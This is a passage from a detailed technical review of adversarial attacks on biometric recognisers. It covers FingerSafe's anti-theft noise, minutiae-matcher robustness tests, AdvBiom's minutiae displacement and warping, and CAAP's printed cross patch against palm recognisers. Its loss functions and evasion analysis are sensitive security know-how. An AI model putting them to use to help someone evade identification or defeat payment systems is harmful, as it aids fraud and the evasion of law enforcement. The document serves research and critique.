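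The third filter, Frangi, does not fit this pattern. It comes from medical imaging, where it is used to pick out blood vessels. With it, Fawkes reached 7.34% and FingerSafe 6.59%, which are nearly the same, and even PGD reached 22.01%. Perhaps the filter turns some ordinary noise into false ridges. A thief who knew about the protection would choose a filter that removes it, so the HG and MHS results matter more to an owner than this one.

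FingerSafe's transfer from a neural network to the minutiae matcher, which has no trained parameters, may be less difficult than it looks. Li and colleagues took FingerSafe's formula for ridge direction from a 1998 enhancement algorithm by Hong, Wan and Jain, and they cite the same algorithm for extracting the minutiae. If the matcher estimates ridge direction with that formula, FingerSafe attacked one of the matcher's components directly, and a matcher with a different estimator might resist the noise better.

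ScatNet, the other recogniser without trained parameters, describes an image with a fixed set of filters. When used after MHS, it accepted 9.70% of the photographs protected by FingerSafe and 57.09% of those protected by Fawkes. The 9.70% was the highest acceptance rate for FingerSafe in these tests.

Li and colleagues did not test neural minutiae extractors because these need training images with the minutiae marked, and HKPolyU has no such marks. They also tested all three filters only with another ResNet50 as the target, not with a different architecture. Their networks were general image models that they had adapted to fingerprints. A network designed for fingerprints, such as AFID, might respond differently, and there seems to be no published test of FingerSafe on one.

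The paper's abstract reports protection of "up to 94.12%". That number matches the fall in ResNet50's identification accuracy from 94.12% to 0% when ResNet50 was also the surrogate. It is therefore a white-box result and does not measure transfer, although the laboratory transfer results are nearly as good.

### After uploading to Twitter and Facebook

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues photographed the fingers of 100 people with an iPhone 12 Pro. They took ten pictures of each, from five angles and at distances of 15 and 30 centimetres, against varied backgrounds. They added noise to the fingertip, uploaded the pictures to private accounts, downloaded them again and cropped each finger at the first knuckle. The table shows how often three recognisers then identified the right person.

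| Platform | Recogniser | Clean | Best rival | FingerSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | ResNet50 | 91.25% | 47.50% | 41.25% |
| Twitter | ResNet50 behind MHS | 76.25% | 31.25% | 15.00% |
| Twitter | ScatNet behind MHS | 78.75% | 45.00% | 37.50% |
| Facebook | ResNet50 | 93.75% | 40.00% | 36.25% |
| Facebook | ResNet50 behind MHS | 80.00% | 38.75% | 11.25% |
| Facebook | ScatNet behind MHS | 88.75% | 75.00% | 52.50% |

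FingerSafe still performed best in every row, but a thief would have succeeded in 11% to 53% of cases. Since a thief needs only one recogniser that works, the relevant success rates are the highest ones, 41.25% on Twitter and 52.50% on Facebook. The abstract instead quotes the best case, a fall of 68.75 points for the filtered ResNet50 on Facebook.

On Twitter, adding the MHS filter to ResNet50 lowered identification of protected photographs from 41.25% to 15.00%, and it also lowered identification of clean ones, so a thief would do better without it. But on ResNet50 without the filter, FingerSafe's lead over the best rival is only 6.25 percentage points on Twitter and 3.75 on Facebook. If the test set had about 80 photographs, as the percentages suggest, those leads are five photographs and three. FingerSafe's large advantage when filters are used matters only if thieves use them, and here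 they would have had little reason to.

It is hard to tell why protection weakened so much. JPEG compression alone is an unlikely cause, because with the MHS filter the thief's success rate was at most 1.47% on compressed HKPolyU pictures, compared with 11% to 15% on the new photographs after upload. The platforms may have resized or otherwise processed the pictures. The new photographs also differ from the HKPolyU ones, and if their ridges were stronger, the same noise would have changed their direction less. Figures for the protected photographs before upload would have separated these two explanations, but the results table doesn't include them.

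Pictures from 15 or 30 centimetres are also close-ups, like the photographs of rings and miniature objects that Malhotra and colleagues collected from Instagram, but recent warnings are mostly about selfies. In a television demonstration described in TRP's *The Innocent ‘’Peace’’ & ‘’Love’’ Gesture In Your Pics* (2026), the Chinese security expert Li Chang used AI tools to extract fingerprints from a celebrity's selfie. Li Chang said this works at about 1.5 metres, and that roughly half the detail is still available between 1.5 and 3 metres. Pei Zhiyong, who directs a security research centre, replied that theft from ordinary selfies is difficult because the light, focus and distance all have to be right. Ridges are fainter at such distances and should also be easier to protect, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

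### How natural do the pictures look?

Li and colleagues asked 55 people to rate the naturalness of pictures on a scale from 1 to 7, at four noise limits for each method. At a setting where FingerSafe blocked more than 85% of identifications, it scored 2.98, while the best competing method, by Malhotra and colleagues, scored 1.87. Li and colleagues call FingerSafe's pictures comparatively natural, which is true relative to that method, but 2.98 is well below the scale's midpoint of 4.

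FingerSafe scored higher in two other surveys in the same paper. In a comparison with blurring it scored 3.56, against 6.20 for unaltered pictures. In a test of the separate loss terms it scored 4.75, against 5.56 for unaltered pictures. The drop in naturalness was 2.64 points in the blurring survey and 0.81 in the loss-term survey. Stricter raters can't explain the larger drop, because the blurring survey also gave unaltered pictures the higher score. The 2.98 in the earlier survey may be due to its varying the noise limit, but the paper doesn't explain the difference between the other two.

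Scores are only comparable within the same survey. People rating fingers for naturalness also probably look more closely than people scrolling past a photograph, so 2.98 may exaggerate how odd the pictures would seem online. The more useful test for an owner would be whether friends notice anything unprompted.

### Blurring and pixelation

Li Chang's simpler advice was to blur, pixelate or smooth the hands before posting. Li and colleagues argue that these methods either protect poorly or look bad, and tested three strengths of each.

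| Protection | ResNet50 | ResNet50 behind HG | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.17% | 88.06% | 6.20 |
| Light blur (σ = 1.5) | 51.12% | 70.77% | 4.00 |
| Medium blur (σ = 2) | 35.20% | 67.04% | 3.60 |
| Strongest blur (σ = 2.5) | 23.51% | 62.83% | 3.04 |
| Pixelation of 30% of the print | 74.25% | 68.53% | 2.16 |
| Pixelation of 50% of the print | 37.06% | 51.19% | 1.78 |
| FingerSafe | 0.00% | 4.60% | 3.56 |

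The percentages are true accept rates, and σ is the width of the blur in pixels. Medium blur looked about as natural as FingerSafe but protected far less.

The comparison is unfair, though. Before matching the blurred pictures, Li and colleagues sharpened them with DeblurGAN, a network for removing blur. They also used an inpainting program, which fills in missing parts of a picture, to repair the pixelated ones. They made no such attempt on FingerSafe's pictures: its two rates are identical to those in the earlier tests without any repair. The thief in this experiment is therefore well equipped against blur and does nothing special against FingerSafe. In addition, FingerSafe's 0% comes from the network on which Li and colleagues computed the noise. (Anyone repeating the test should also check the inpainting program, because the paper's reference for it leads to a method for medical PET scans.)

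Both alternatives were also rather weak. Pixelation covered at most half of the print, which left the ridges elsewhere untouched. For the blur, a short calculation shows how much of the print remained. If the ridges are d pixels apart, a Gaussian blur of width σ multiplies their contrast by

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\pi^2\sigma^2}{d^2}\right).$$

Blurring fails in this experiment because Li and colleagues kept it light enough to look natural. For ridges nine pixels apart, the three blurs leave about 58%, 38% and 22% of the contrast, and enhancement filters are designed to strengthen such faint ridges. A blur with σ = 5 would leave about 0.2%. Even ridges that vary by 60 grey levels either side of the average would then vary by only 0.14, far less than the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record, which is one grey level.

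Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Palmprint De-Identification Using Diffusion Model for High-Quality and Diverse Synthesis*, found the same weakness in light blur on palms, without any sharpening. MTCC, a recogniser with handcrafted line filters, identified 100% of the blurred palms and 97.92% of the pixelated ones. CCNet, a neural recogniser, identified fewer than 1% of either, but in verification it still accepted about 94% of the blurred palms as their owners'. An owner who had tested only CCNet's identification would have thought the pictures safe. The blur changed the image by only about two grey levels on average, so the result doesn't show that heavy blurring would fail.

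Both recognisers rejected more than 99% of pictures in which the palm was completely covered. Li and colleagues dismiss this kind of masking because people don't want to post pictures like that. That may be true when the subject is a ring or a flower, but in a group selfie, cropping or heavily blurring a fingertip would often do little harm to the picture, and neither method depends on which recogniser the thief has.

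### Replication and later work

No independent group appears to have repeated the FingerSafe experiments. The abstract of the 2024 journal version gives the same two headline figures, 94.12% and 68.75%. Li and colleagues have published their code, so replication is possible, but suitable photographs are scarce. According to *Generation of Synthetic Fingerphotos with GANs* (2026), there are few datasets of contactless prints, they are often far smaller than contact-print datasets, and privacy risks prevent wide distribution. Synthetic fingerphotos might help if their ridges respond to noise as real ones do.

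*Peace-Zeichen im Selfie* (Hesse, 2026) reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security warns that sharp selfies can expose fingerprints, and that thieves can reconstruct a print more completely the more such pictures they find. In their FingerSafe tests, Li and colleagues protected and matched photographs one at a time. A thief with ten pictures of the same finger could look for ridges that agree across all of them, and nobody seems to have tested FingerSafe against that. Older photographs that the owner posted without protection would also help the thief.

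An older method protects the finger itself rather than the image file. Researchers at Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) made a jamming pattern, worn on the fingertip, that prevents a thief from extracting the print from a photograph but still lets an ordinary contact sensor read the finger. Unlike software on the owner's phone, the pattern works against every camera in the room, including other people's, but the owner has to wear it.

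Research on protective noise continues mainly for faces. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that computes a protective mask specific to one person from only one photograph. There seems to be no equivalent for fingers, and it would be harder to design because the noise has to follow the ridges, whose position and angle change from one photograph to the next.

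The closest later work is the palm system from Yan and colleagues, which replaces the skin texture instead of adding noise to it. The software cuts out the palm and fills the gap using a diffusion model, a type of image generator that starts from random noise. The model receives a heavily compressed description of the original palm and a starting point that contains 10% of the original's encoding, which is enough to keep the colour and lighting plausible. Generating a new palm takes two to three seconds on a graphics card. The method uses no surrogate and has no pixel budget, so it avoids fitting the noise to one network.

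Ridge-direction noise works much better on some recognisers than on others. Across four sets of photographs, MTCC rejected between 50% and 95% of the altered palms, and CCNet between 9% and 51%. On the set where CCNet rejected 9%, a login system using the threshold Yan and colleagues chose would have accepted the other 91%. They argue that the rejection rate is misleading here because it depends on the threshold, and they prefer their own measure, by which the scores moved 71% of the way towards those of strangers. But login systems use a threshold, so the rejection rate still matters for them.

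A third recogniser, EEHNet, still identified between 50% and 72% of people across five sets of photographs, because it reads the whole hand and the new texture replaces only the palm. Fingers may have a similar problem. Malhotra and colleagues cite earlier research that found identifying detail in all three segments of a finger, but Li and colleagues protected only the part above the first knuckle.

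Yan and colleagues also criticise earlier methods, apparently including FingerSafe, for producing unrealistic pictures. They don't test any of those methods, so it remains unclear whether new skin or carefully aimed noise better balances protection and appearance.

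## What happens when minutiae are moved and ridges are bent?

FingerSafe adds faint noise without moving the ridges. Moving the minutiae is a more direct way to defeat a recogniser that compares them. How far they have to move depends on how much error the matcher tolerates, which researchers had measured before anyone used it to design this kind of attack.

Grosz, Paulter and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Evaluation of Fingerprint Matchers*, tested two unnamed commercial minutiae matchers and the open-source program SourceAFIS. They edited the list of minutiae that the matcher receives rather than the fingerprint image, so any failure came from the matcher and not from the software that finds the minutiae. The lists came from SFinGe, a program that draws artificial fingerprints and records the true position of every minutia.

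### Editing the list of minutiae

The first experiment used realistic amounts of error, based on an earlier study that compared automatic extractors with hand-marked points on 3,458 real prints. On average, the extractors misplaced a minutia by 4 pixels and turned it by about 7 degrees. They missed 21% of the true minutiae and added false ones equal to 52% of the true number. Grosz and colleagues made 100 altered copies of each of 10,000 minutiae lists and recorded how much the match scores varied. In a second experiment, they increased each change in eight steps and measured the true accept rate at a false accept rate of 0.01%.

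| Change | Realistic amount | Spread of scores | Where accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutiae displaced | 4 pixels and 7° | 0.001 | Steeply, at 15 to 20 pixels |
| Minutiae removed | 21% | 0.005 to 0.009 | Steeply, at 80% to 85% |
| False minutiae added | 52% | 0.002 to 0.005 | Never, for the commercial matchers |
| Smooth distortion | 0.66 (explained below) | 0.025 to 0.029 | Gradually |

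The spread is a standard deviation, on a score scale of 0 to 1. It is a poor measure of damage because a change that lowered every score equally would have no spread. For one commercial matcher, removing minutiae gave a larger spread (0.009) than removing, adding and displacing them together (0.006), although the combination lowered the average score more. The accuracy results are more useful to an attacker.

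Planting false minutiae requires only tiny changes to an image, but it seems to be a poor strategy on its own. The commercial matchers were unaffected even when the list was filled to the 255 points that the standard format allows. Moving minutiae works, but only past 15 or 20 pixels, which is about two ridge spacings if the ridges lie nine pixels apart. Displacement alone may need to be larger, since Grosz and colleagues also rotated the minutiae at random in this test, by angles that grew with the displacement.

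Combining changes reduces accuracy far more than making any one of them alone. Displacing minutiae by 10 pixels, removing 40% of them, or doubling their number with false ones each left accuracy above 95%, but all three together brought it close to zero. A matcher seems to tolerate a limited amount of error, which several moderate changes can together exceed.

SourceAFIS lost accuracy fastest in every test. An attacker would not learn of such a weakness from overall accuracy, though. In tests that Grosz, Engelsma and Jain published in 2020, the system with the best overall accuracy was not necessarily the best at each stage.

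### Why a smooth bend does more harm

Of all the realistic changes, smooth distortion lowered the average score of genuine pairs the most. This may be because a matcher aligns two prints with a single shift and rotation. Random errors of 4 pixels point in all directions, so the best alignment is still nearly right and the leftover errors are small. A single shift and rotation can't undo a stretch. If a print 300 pixels wide stretches by 10% and the matcher lines up the centre, points at the edges are 15 pixels out of place. But two minutiae that were 20 pixels apart are now 22 pixels apart, so each small neighbourhood looks almost normal.

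Skin does this every time someone presses a finger on glass. Grosz and colleagues took their distortions from a model by Si and colleagues, who had recorded 320 videos of fingers being distorted against a sensor. For each video, Si and colleagues matched the minutiae in the first frame with those in the last and worked out how every part of the print had moved. They then used principal component analysis to find the main patterns of movement. A new distortion d is the average movement plus random amounts of those patterns:

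$$d=\bar d+\sum_{i=1}^{2}c_i\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,e_i .$$

Each e_i is a pattern, such as a twist or a sideways push, and √λ_i is its typical size in the videos. (The equation in Grosz and colleagues' paper lacks the plus sign and puts e_i under the root, which must be typesetting errors.) The random multipliers c_i average zero, and their standard deviation, which is 0.66 for the realistic strength in the table, sets the strength of the distortion.

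Someone trying to evade identification could use distortion without access to the image file. Grosz and colleagues cite Si and colleagues' finding that people can hide their identity by deliberately distorting the print while the sensor captures it.

### Redrawing a print with its minutiae moved

In the fingerprint version of AdvBiom, published in January 2023, Deb and colleagues apply the two most promising changes, displacement and distortion, to the fingerprint image. They chose the image because an attacker is more likely to have a picture of a print than the list of minutiae inside a commercial product.

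AdvBiom first finds the minutiae with an existing neural extractor. The extractor turns the print into a minutiae map, a stack of 12 heat maps each as large as the print. Each heat map, or channel, represents one of 12 directions spaced 30 degrees apart. A minutia appears as a bright spot at its position, in the channel closest to its direction.

Interpolation gives the directions that fall between two channels. Suppose the channels for 60, 90 and 120 degrees have the values 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7 at one point. A parabola through these values peaks one-sixth of the way from the second channel to the third, so the direction is 95 degrees. The last channel (330 degrees) and the first (0 degrees) count as neighbours because they are also 30 degrees apart.

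AdvBiom then makes a target map by moving every spot 20 pixels in a random direction, counted as the horizontal shift plus the vertical shift. The straight-line distance is therefore between 14 pixels, for a diagonal move of 10 pixels each way, and 20 pixels, for a purely horizontal or vertical move. In Grosz and colleagues' tests, accuracy dropped steeply at around this distance.

The next part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. It takes the original print and the target map and draws a new print whose ridges end and fork where the target map says they should. During training, the extractor reads the new print, and the first loss compares the resulting map with the target:

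$$\mathcal L_{sim}=\lVert H_{target}-H_{pred}\rVert_1 .$$

This is the sum of the absolute differences over all positions and channels. A second loss is meant to push the new map away from the original one:

$$\mathcal L_{dis}=\frac{1}{\lVert H_{pred}-H_{probe}\rVert_1},$$

where H_probe is the map of the original print. Deb and colleagues describe the loss this way, but their printed formula has H_target in place of H_pred. Since neither H_target nor H_probe depends on what the autoencoder draws, the printed version would be a constant and would teach it nothing. Anyone who rebuilds AdvBiom should use the version above.

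### Bending the result through 16 points

A second network looks at the print and chooses 16 control points. Si and colleagues' model supplies a displacement for each of them, and a thin-plate spline carries the rest of the image along. The spline gets its name from a thin metal sheet: if someone forces it through a few fixed points, it takes the shape with the least bending. For an image, the rule is

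$$T(p)=a+Bp+\sum_{i=1}^{16}w_i\,\lVert p-q_i\rVert^2\log\lVert p-q_i\rVert ,$$

where p is any position in the print and q_i are the control points. The vector a shifts the whole image, and the matrix B rotates, stretches or shears it. The sum adds the bending. Software solves for the weights w_i so that every control point lands exactly on its new position, and everything between the control points moves smoothly.

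In AdvBiom, Deb and colleagues set the distortion strength to 2.0, three times the realistic value of 0.66. With the usual scaling, a multiplier c_i of 2 means a distortion two standard deviations from the average in the videos. Multipliers fall outside the range from −2 to 2 about once in 400 draws at the realistic setting, but nearly once in three at AdvBiom's.

The remaining losses keep the picture believable. One is the average absolute difference in pixel value between the original and each of the two altered versions, before and after the warp. The other comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real prints from altered ones while the rest of the system learns to fool it. The total is

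$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{gan}+0.05\,\mathcal L_{sim}+500{,}000\,\mathcal L_{dis}+1{,}000\,\mathcal L_{pixel}.$$

L_dis is one divided by a sum over hundreds of thousands of map values, so it is very small, which helps explain why it is given such a large weight.

These losses don't use a fingerprint matcher, whereas the face version of AdvBiom trains against a face recogniser. The extractor is still a partial surrogate, because the displaced minutiae help only if the target model's extractor also detects them. Training used 120,000 rolled fingerprints (prints taken by rolling the finger from one side to the other), and altering a new print takes about 0.35 seconds.

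The losses also cast doubt on Deb and colleagues' claim that the second network learns to distort salient points. The two minutiae losses apply to the print before the warp. Only the pixel loss and the discriminator apply to the warped print, and both push it to look like the original. Nothing in the training rewards the network for choosing points whose movement would lower a match score. The damage done by the warp therefore comes mainly from the setting of 2.0, and 16 control points picked at random might work about as well. Testing random warps of the same strength would settle this, as would separate results for displacement and distortion, but Deb and colleagues report results only for the two together.

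### Results on three matchers

The tests used two commercial products, VeriFinger 11.0 and Innovatrics 7.6, and DeepPrint, a neural network that turns a print into an embedding. For comparison, Deb and colleagues used DeepPrint to compute four pixel-level attacks: FGSM, its repeated version I-FGSM, PGD, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a model's decision boundary. The table gives true accept rates at a false accept rate of 0.01%. SD4 has 2,000 pairs of prints and SD14 has 27,000. FVC 2004, from a fingerprint competition, has 1,369 genuine pairs and includes many distorted prints.

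| Prints | Matcher | Clean | Strongest pixel attack | AdvBiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD4 | VeriFinger | 99.05% | 95.00% | 56.25% |
| SD4 | Innovatrics | 97.00% | 92.65% | 41.35% |
| SD4 | DeepPrint | 94.55% | 30.40% | 46.35% |
| SD14 | VeriFinger | 99.42% | Uncertain | 37.67% |
| SD14 | Innovatrics | 98.24% | 90.84% | 25.69% |
| SD14 | DeepPrint | 96.52% | 31.44% | 69.42% |
| FVC 2004 | VeriFinger | 94.89% | 86.92% | 22.31% |
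| FVC 2004 | Innovatrics | 94.15% | 82.32% | 5.52% |
| FVC 2004 | DeepPrint | 75.36% | 6.87% | 20.62% |

AdvBiom is clearly the stronger attack on the commercial matchers. It does the most harm on FVC 2004, perhaps because those prints are already distorted and the matchers can tolerate little more. It works about equally well on arches, loops and whorls, with VeriFinger accepting 56% to 59% of each pattern type on SD4.

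The alterations are less impressive as a practical means of evasion. On SD4, they lowered VeriFinger's average score for genuine pairs from 183.87 to 55.55, still above the match threshold of 48. Border and police systems also usually compare all ten fingers. If each finger had an independent 43.75% chance of evading VeriFinger, as on SD4, all ten would evade it about once in 4,000 attempts.

One cell in the table is marked "Uncertain" because the published figures almost certainly contain an error. VeriFinger's rates under the four pixel attacks are 95.20%, 98.30%, 95.00% and 97.60% on both SD4 and SD14. SD4 has 2,000 pairs, so every rate must be a multiple of 0.05%, and all four are. SD14 has 27,000 pairs, so its rates can differ by as little as 0.004%, which makes four matches to two decimal places very unlikely. Somebody probably copied the SD4 figures into the SD14 row. The comparison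 on SD4 is still valid, and so are the Innovatrics results on both sets.

There is also a smaller mismatch between the average rate for the five pattern types (57.45%, with 400 prints each) and the main result for the same prints (56.25%). The rates before the attack agree exactly. AdvBiom displaces minutiae at random, so the two figures may come from different runs.

### Is it the texture, or the access?

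Deb and colleagues attribute the pattern to the features each matcher uses. They think DeepPrint relies heavily on a print's texture, the fine detail of its grey levels, which pixel noise changes. The noise does not move the minutiae, so it hardly affects the commercial matchers.

That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because the noise was computed on DeepPrint. The pixel attacks are therefore white-box attacks on DeepPrint but rely on transfer to work against the commercial matchers. Noise computed on a minutiae matcher might well defeat that matcher and leave DeepPrint almost untouched. One way to separate the two explanations would be to compute noise on a second texture-based network and test it on both DeepPrint and VeriFinger. The FingerSafe experiments come closer to this and partly support the texture explanation, because PGD noise computed on one network defeated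 another bare network almost completely but was far less effective against a filtered minutiae matcher.

AdvBiom's own results are a fairer test in one respect, since it had no access to any of the three matchers. If DeepPrint depends less on minutiae, moving them should affect it least. This holds on SD14, by a margin of more than 30 percentage points. But DeepPrint falls between the two commercial products on SD4, and on FVC 2004 it keeps 27% of its original rate, compared with 24% for VeriFinger. A warp moves texture as well as minutiae, so there may be no reason to expect a clean pattern.

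The DeepPrint results on FVC 2004 call for some caution. Grosz and colleagues say that a 2019 network by Engelsma, Cao and Jain, apparently DeepPrint, outperformed the best minutiae matchers on this set, but in Deb and colleagues' tests it starts almost 20 points behind them. The two tests may have used different settings, or the copy of DeepPrint that Deb and colleagues used may be weak.

The comparison between AdvBiom and the pixel attacks is also uneven, because AdvBiom doesn't limit how much each pixel can change and only penalizes the average difference. Deb and colleagues don't give the per-pixel limit for the pixel attacks on fingerprints, so readers can't tell how well those attacks would have done with a higher one.

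These attacks seem to have been weaker than they could have been. On SD4, FGSM cut DeepPrint's rate to 36.20% in a single step, but I-FGSM cut it only to 64.15% and PGD to 68.75%. Repeating the step on the same model with the same budget normally makes an attack stronger, and in the FingerSafe tests PGD almost completely defeated its own surrogate. The repeated attacks here may have had too few steps or too small a budget, in which case their measured transfer to VeriFinger is also too low. A fairer comparison would increase the pixel noise until people noticed it as often as they notice AdvBiom's changes, and then measure both.

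### Does the altered image still show the same finger?

Pixel noise within a small bound leaves every ridge in place, so a person can see that the finger is the same and that the recogniser has made a mistake. With AdvBiom, it is less clear that the recogniser is wrong. If every minutia has moved by about two ridge widths, an expert might also decide that the prints come from different fingers, and a matcher that rejects the pair is arguably right.

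Deb and colleagues offer two scores as evidence that the altered prints are still good fingerprints. The first, fingerprintness, runs from 0 to 1, and AdvBiom's prints average 0.86. Yoon and Jain (2013), in *Is there a fingerprint pattern in the image?*, base this score on how abnormal the ridge flow in an image is. In a real print, the flow forms an overall arch with zero, two or four singular points, which are the centres of loops and the triangular junctions where three ridge flows meet. Their method fits a smooth flow that follows these rules and checks how well the image agrees with it. It examines one image at a time, so a perfect print from a different person would also score highly.

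The second is NFIQ 2, the NIST quality score, which runs from 0 to 100. *NFIQ 2* (Tabassi, Olsen and colleagues, 2021) describes how the software predicts an image's usefulness for recognition. It measures features such as the clarity of the ridges, the consistency of their direction, the evenness of ridges and valleys, and the number and quality of minutiae. Moving a minutia and redrawing clean ridges around it can leave all of these nearly unchanged. The score can therefore help identify prints that may fail to match because they are blurred or incomplete, but it can't show that minutiae are in the wrong places.

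NFIQ 2 may not suit these prints well either, because AdvBiom was trained on rolled prints and Tabassi and colleagues developed NFIQ 2 for plain impressions, where the finger is pressed flat. They left its performance on rolled prints to a possible later report. NIST now offers version 2.3, but Deb and colleagues used 2.0, so anyone repeating the test with the newer version would need to check that the two give comparable scores.

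Real fingerprints that have been deliberately altered can receive a high quality grade and still fail to match. *Altered Fingerprints* (Yoon, Feng and Jain, 2012) examined prints of people who had cut, burned or transplanted the skin of their fingertips. The original NFIQ gave two of the altered prints its best grade, but when VeriFinger compared them with earlier prints of the same fingers, they scored 19 and 28, well below the threshold of 41. NFIQ also gave its best grade to an artificial ridge pattern that is unlikely ever to appear on a fingertip.

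Yoon and colleagues also write that such prints are dangerous for database operators because well-made imitations pass the quality check and can confuse human examiners. AdvBiom's high scores similarly suggest that an automatic quality check would let many of the altered images through, which is useful to an evader, but the scores do not show whether the matcher was wrong to reject them.

AdvBiom's two changes probably affect ridge structure differently. A smooth warp that doesn't fold the image over itself preserves the ridge connections and the number of ridges between any two minutiae. An examiner who counts ridges could therefore still recognise the finger, and software that estimated the warp could in principle reverse it. Displacing each minutia separately breaks those relations. A minutia moved 20 pixels straight across the ridges passes about two of them, and the finished image doesn't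 show where it started.

Deb and colleagues did not ask fingerprint examiners to compare the altered prints with the originals. Showing examiners the warp and the displacement separately would reveal how many of the rejections were mistakes. Whether a rejection was a mistake doesn't matter to an evader as long as the search misses the record. It matters more to a company that wants to make its matcher robust, because a matcher trained to accept prints with freely rearranged minutiae might also start accepting other people's prints.

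## Can a printed patch disturb the lines of a palm?

FingerSafe and AdvBiom both alter an image file, so an evader still has to get that file into the system. A patch stuck to the skin avoids this problem because the camera photographs it along with the hand. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CAAP*, computed such a patch for palm recognisers, which some shops already use for payments. They made the patch a cross so that it would cut across the long lines of the palm, and they designed a single patch to work on every hand.

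### What a palm recogniser reads

A palm has a few deep principal lines, many thinner wrinkles, and the same kind of fine ridges as a fingertip. Kong and Zhang (2004), in *Competitive Coding Scheme for Palmprint Verification*, write that lines and general texture are the clearest features at low resolutions such as 100 dots per inch. Fingerprints are usually scanned at 500 dots per inch, so ridges nine pixels apart in a fingerprint scan would be less than two pixels apart at 100, too close to show up separately.

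Before recognition, software crops a square from the middle of the palm, using the gaps between the fingers to set its position and angle. Li, Liang and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on such squares in *Touchless Palmprint Recognition based on 3D Gabor Template and Block Feature Refinement* (2021). They mapped which areas influenced the result and concluded that the lines mattered most. In their hard cases, images of the same palm failed to match mainly because the principal lines were misaligned, and the wrongly accepted pairs all had similar lines.

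Lines and wrinkles alone can be enough for recognition. In *Palmprint Decomposer*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated them from the colour and lighting of the skin and compared palms using only the line maps. The equal error rate fell from 1.11% with the original images to 0.89% with the line maps on the Tongji dataset, and from 1.21% to 1.16% on IITD. Only one of 15 groups of images did much worse, with its error rate rising from 0.81% to 1.49%. They measured these rates with MTCC, which detects lines anyway, so a neural network may still use other details.

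### From orientation codes to CompNet and CCNet

Kong and Zhang's method, the Competitive Code, records only the direction of the lines. At each point it applies six Gabor filters, oriented 30 degrees apart, and stores the number (0 to 5) of the filter that responds most strongly to a dark line. It ignores how strong the response was, so changing the contrast of the whole picture doesn't change the code. Points that aren't on a line also get a number, so every palm's code has the same length.

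To compare two palms, the software averages the difference in direction over all N points:

$$D=\frac{1}{3N}\sum\min\big(|p-q|,\;6-|p-q|\big),$$

where p and q are the two codes at the same point. The minimum handles the wrap-around of angles, so codes 0 and 5 are one step apart, not five. Perpendicular lines are three steps apart, so D runs from 0 to 1. On 7,752 images of 386 palms, Kong and Zhang reached a true accept rate of 98.4% with about one false match in 30 million comparisons.

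Researchers began applying general-purpose networks to palmprints around 2015, but according to Gao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning in Palmprint Recognition*, the networks often performed poorly until they were combined with the older coding ideas. *CompNet*, from 2021, keeps the Gabor filters but adjusts them during training. It also replaces the choice of a single winning direction with a softmax, which gives each direction a share according to its strength. CCNet, which also appeared in the palm de-identification tests, builds on this design. According to *PalmBridge* (2026), CCNet's competition includes positions in the image as well as directions.

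The softmax also makes an attacker's work easier, because its output changes smoothly and the attacker can compute its gradient with respect to the pixels. Picking a strict winner gives no useful gradient, since the result stays the same under small changes and then switches suddenly.

### How CAAP computes its patch

Liu and colleagues attack classifiers, which give every known person a score and name the person with the highest one. With z_y as the score of the true owner and z_j as that of anyone else, the main loss is

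$$\mathcal L_{adv}=\mathbb E\Big[\max\big(z_y-\max_{j\ne y}z_j+\kappa,\;0\big)\Big].$$

If the owner scores 7, the highest-scoring stranger scores 5 and the margin κ is 1, the loss is 3. The loss reaches zero once a stranger outscores the owner by 1. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over many palms and simulated captures, which stops the pattern from depending on one hand or one kind of light.

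The full objective adds three terms:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{adv}+\lambda_{id}\mathcal L_{id}+\lambda_{tv}\mathcal L_{tv}+\lambda_{vis}\mathcal L_{vis}.$$

L_id comes from a second network, MS-DIFE, which compares the clean and patched palms at several scales, and it favours patches that separate their features. L_tv penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, because a printer or camera may lose very fine detail. L_vis keeps the patched image close to the original. The attack has no ε limit because a patch may completely change the pixels it covers.

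Two more modules alter the image during training. The placement module, ASIT, shifts, rotates and resizes the patch to suit each palm, and adjusts the patch's brightness and contrast. A capture simulator, RaS, then varies the lighting and adds sensor noise to the whole image.

None of CAAP's four loss terms measures the direction of a palm line, whereas FingerSafe calculates how far each ridge has turned. CAAP's only explicit link to palm structure is the cross shape of its patch.

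### Six source networks and a seventh target

In most of the tests, Liu and colleagues computed the patch on the same network they attacked. In the harder hold-out test, they computed it on six networks and tried it on a seventh. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly identified images that the network assigns to somebody else once the patch is added. CSPA is an earlier cross-shaped patch from general computer vision.

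| Unseen network | PGD patch | CSPA | CAAP, square | CAAP, cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCNet | 0.17% | 41.45% | 7.95% | 79.25% |
| CompNet | 12.22% | 96.98% | 60.98% | 98.71% |
| CO3Net | 13.61% | 96.60% | 72.49% | 96.70% |
| VGG-16 | 87.05% | 96.28% | 99.18% | 89.50% |
| ResNet-18 | 73.52% | 84.75% | 83.47% | 85.30% |
| MobileNetV2 | 22.17% | 43.75% | 91.03% | 92.97% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 30.17% | 83.67% | 96.15% | 96.53% |

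The cross does best on every network except VGG-16, where the square does best. Its lead over the square is large on the three networks designed for palms (the top three rows) and small on the others where it leads. The unseen network sometimes resembles some of the six sources, though. When CCNet is the target, for example, the sources include CompNet and CO3Net, which use the same idea of competing directions. A harder test would compute the patch without any of the three palm networks.

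The success rate is also calculated without an acceptance threshold. If a patched palm gets a low score for everyone, the network still outputs an identity, and a wrong one counts as a successful attack. A payment terminal would probably refuse such a palm. Refusal would suit someone avoiding identification, but not someone trying to pay from another person's account.

Liu and colleagues also computed patches on Tongji and used them unchanged on IITD, which has different people and a different camera. This table compares those results with the results for patches computed on IITD itself.

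| Network | Cross from IITD | Cross from Tongji | Square from IITD | Square from Tongji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCNet | 79.48% | 27.78% | 31.65% | 28.02% |
| CompNet | 92.98% | 69.51% | 67.09% | 60.07% |
| CO3Net | 87.39% | 87.16% | 63.63% | 74.21% |
| ResNet-18 | 88.71% | 92.83% | 70.65% | 86.59% |
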